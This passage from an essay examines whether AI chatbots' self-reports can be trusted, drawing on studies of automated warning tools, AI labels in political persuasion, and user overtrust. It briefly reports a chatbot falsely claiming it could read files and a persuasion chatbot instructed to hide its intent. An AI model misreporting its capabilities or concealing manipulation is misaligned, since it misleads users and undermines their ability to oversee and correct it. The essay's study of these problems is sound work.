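Until training improves self-reports, a product could warn users about doubtful ones. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that has a second AI model check each chatbot response for 14 kinds of problem, including false claims about what the chatbot can do or has done. One participant noticed a chatbot claiming it could read files it could not access.

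The 45 participants used chatbots for a week with the warnings hidden and then for a week with them visible. Afterwards, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they questioned, checked or asked for sources for 8.7 percent of flagged responses in the first week and 10.8 percent in the second, and participants' rates did not differ statistically significantly between the two weeks. The study had no control group, so even a clear difference might have had a cause other than the warnings.

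Some participants also took the checker's "No issues detected" message to mean that a response was accurate, and one wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". The checker was not nearly reliable enough to justify that trust. In an earlier test, it agreed with the researchers 75 percent of the time about whether a conversation contained any problem. It also couldn't always detect whether a chatbot had searched the web or used saved notes, so it could flag a true self-report as false.

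Warnings may work better when they give people new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without any label and 13.1 points with a label identifying it as an AI. When they also saw its instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them, they moved only 6.3 points.

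The label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes may fail for the same reason, while "This chatbot can't see your privacy settings" tells users which answer to doubt. This comparison extrapolates from an experiment on political persuasion, which measured whether people were less persuaded, not whether they got better at telling true claims from false ones.

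Rules about what chatbots disclose can also give users little useful information. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, which most chatbot users already know. Anthropic's note to Claude about two suspended models is more informative because it lets Claude tell users where its answer came from. A rule that only requires a model to express uncertainty is less useful because it adds the same caveat to true and false reports.

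### Could better reports make users too trusting?

Even if training makes self-reports more accurate, it could raise users' trust by more than the improvement justifies. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that people may not notice an explanation is unfaithful if it is plausible. Hong and Roth's experiment somewhat supports this worry, since GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident about predicting its answers but hardly any better at it. The training studies measured how accurate the reports were, not how people reacted to them, so we don't know how large the problem is.

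As a hypothetical example of how training could affect oversight, suppose it raises the share of true reports from 30 to 60 percent, while the share of reports that users believe rises from 60 to 95 percent. Suppose also that users are equally likely to believe true and false reports.

| Out of 100 reports | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 70 | 40 |
| False reports that users believe | 42 | 38 |
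| False reports that users question | 28 | 2 |

Although the reports are twice as accurate, users believe nearly as many false ones as before. If trust had stayed at 60 percent, they would have believed only 24. They also question far fewer reports, so they would have fewer chances to discover a fault hidden by a false report.

One way to limit this is to have models include a test with their explanations. Karvonen and colleagues did this in some of their training examples. In one, the model explains that the names "max" and "min" misled it, then adds that the user can verify this by renaming them. A chatbot could tell a hiring manager that it ranked an applicant second because of a two-year gap in her employment, and suggest removing the gap and asking again several times. If the applicant still came second nearly every time, the manager would have good reason to doubt the explanation.
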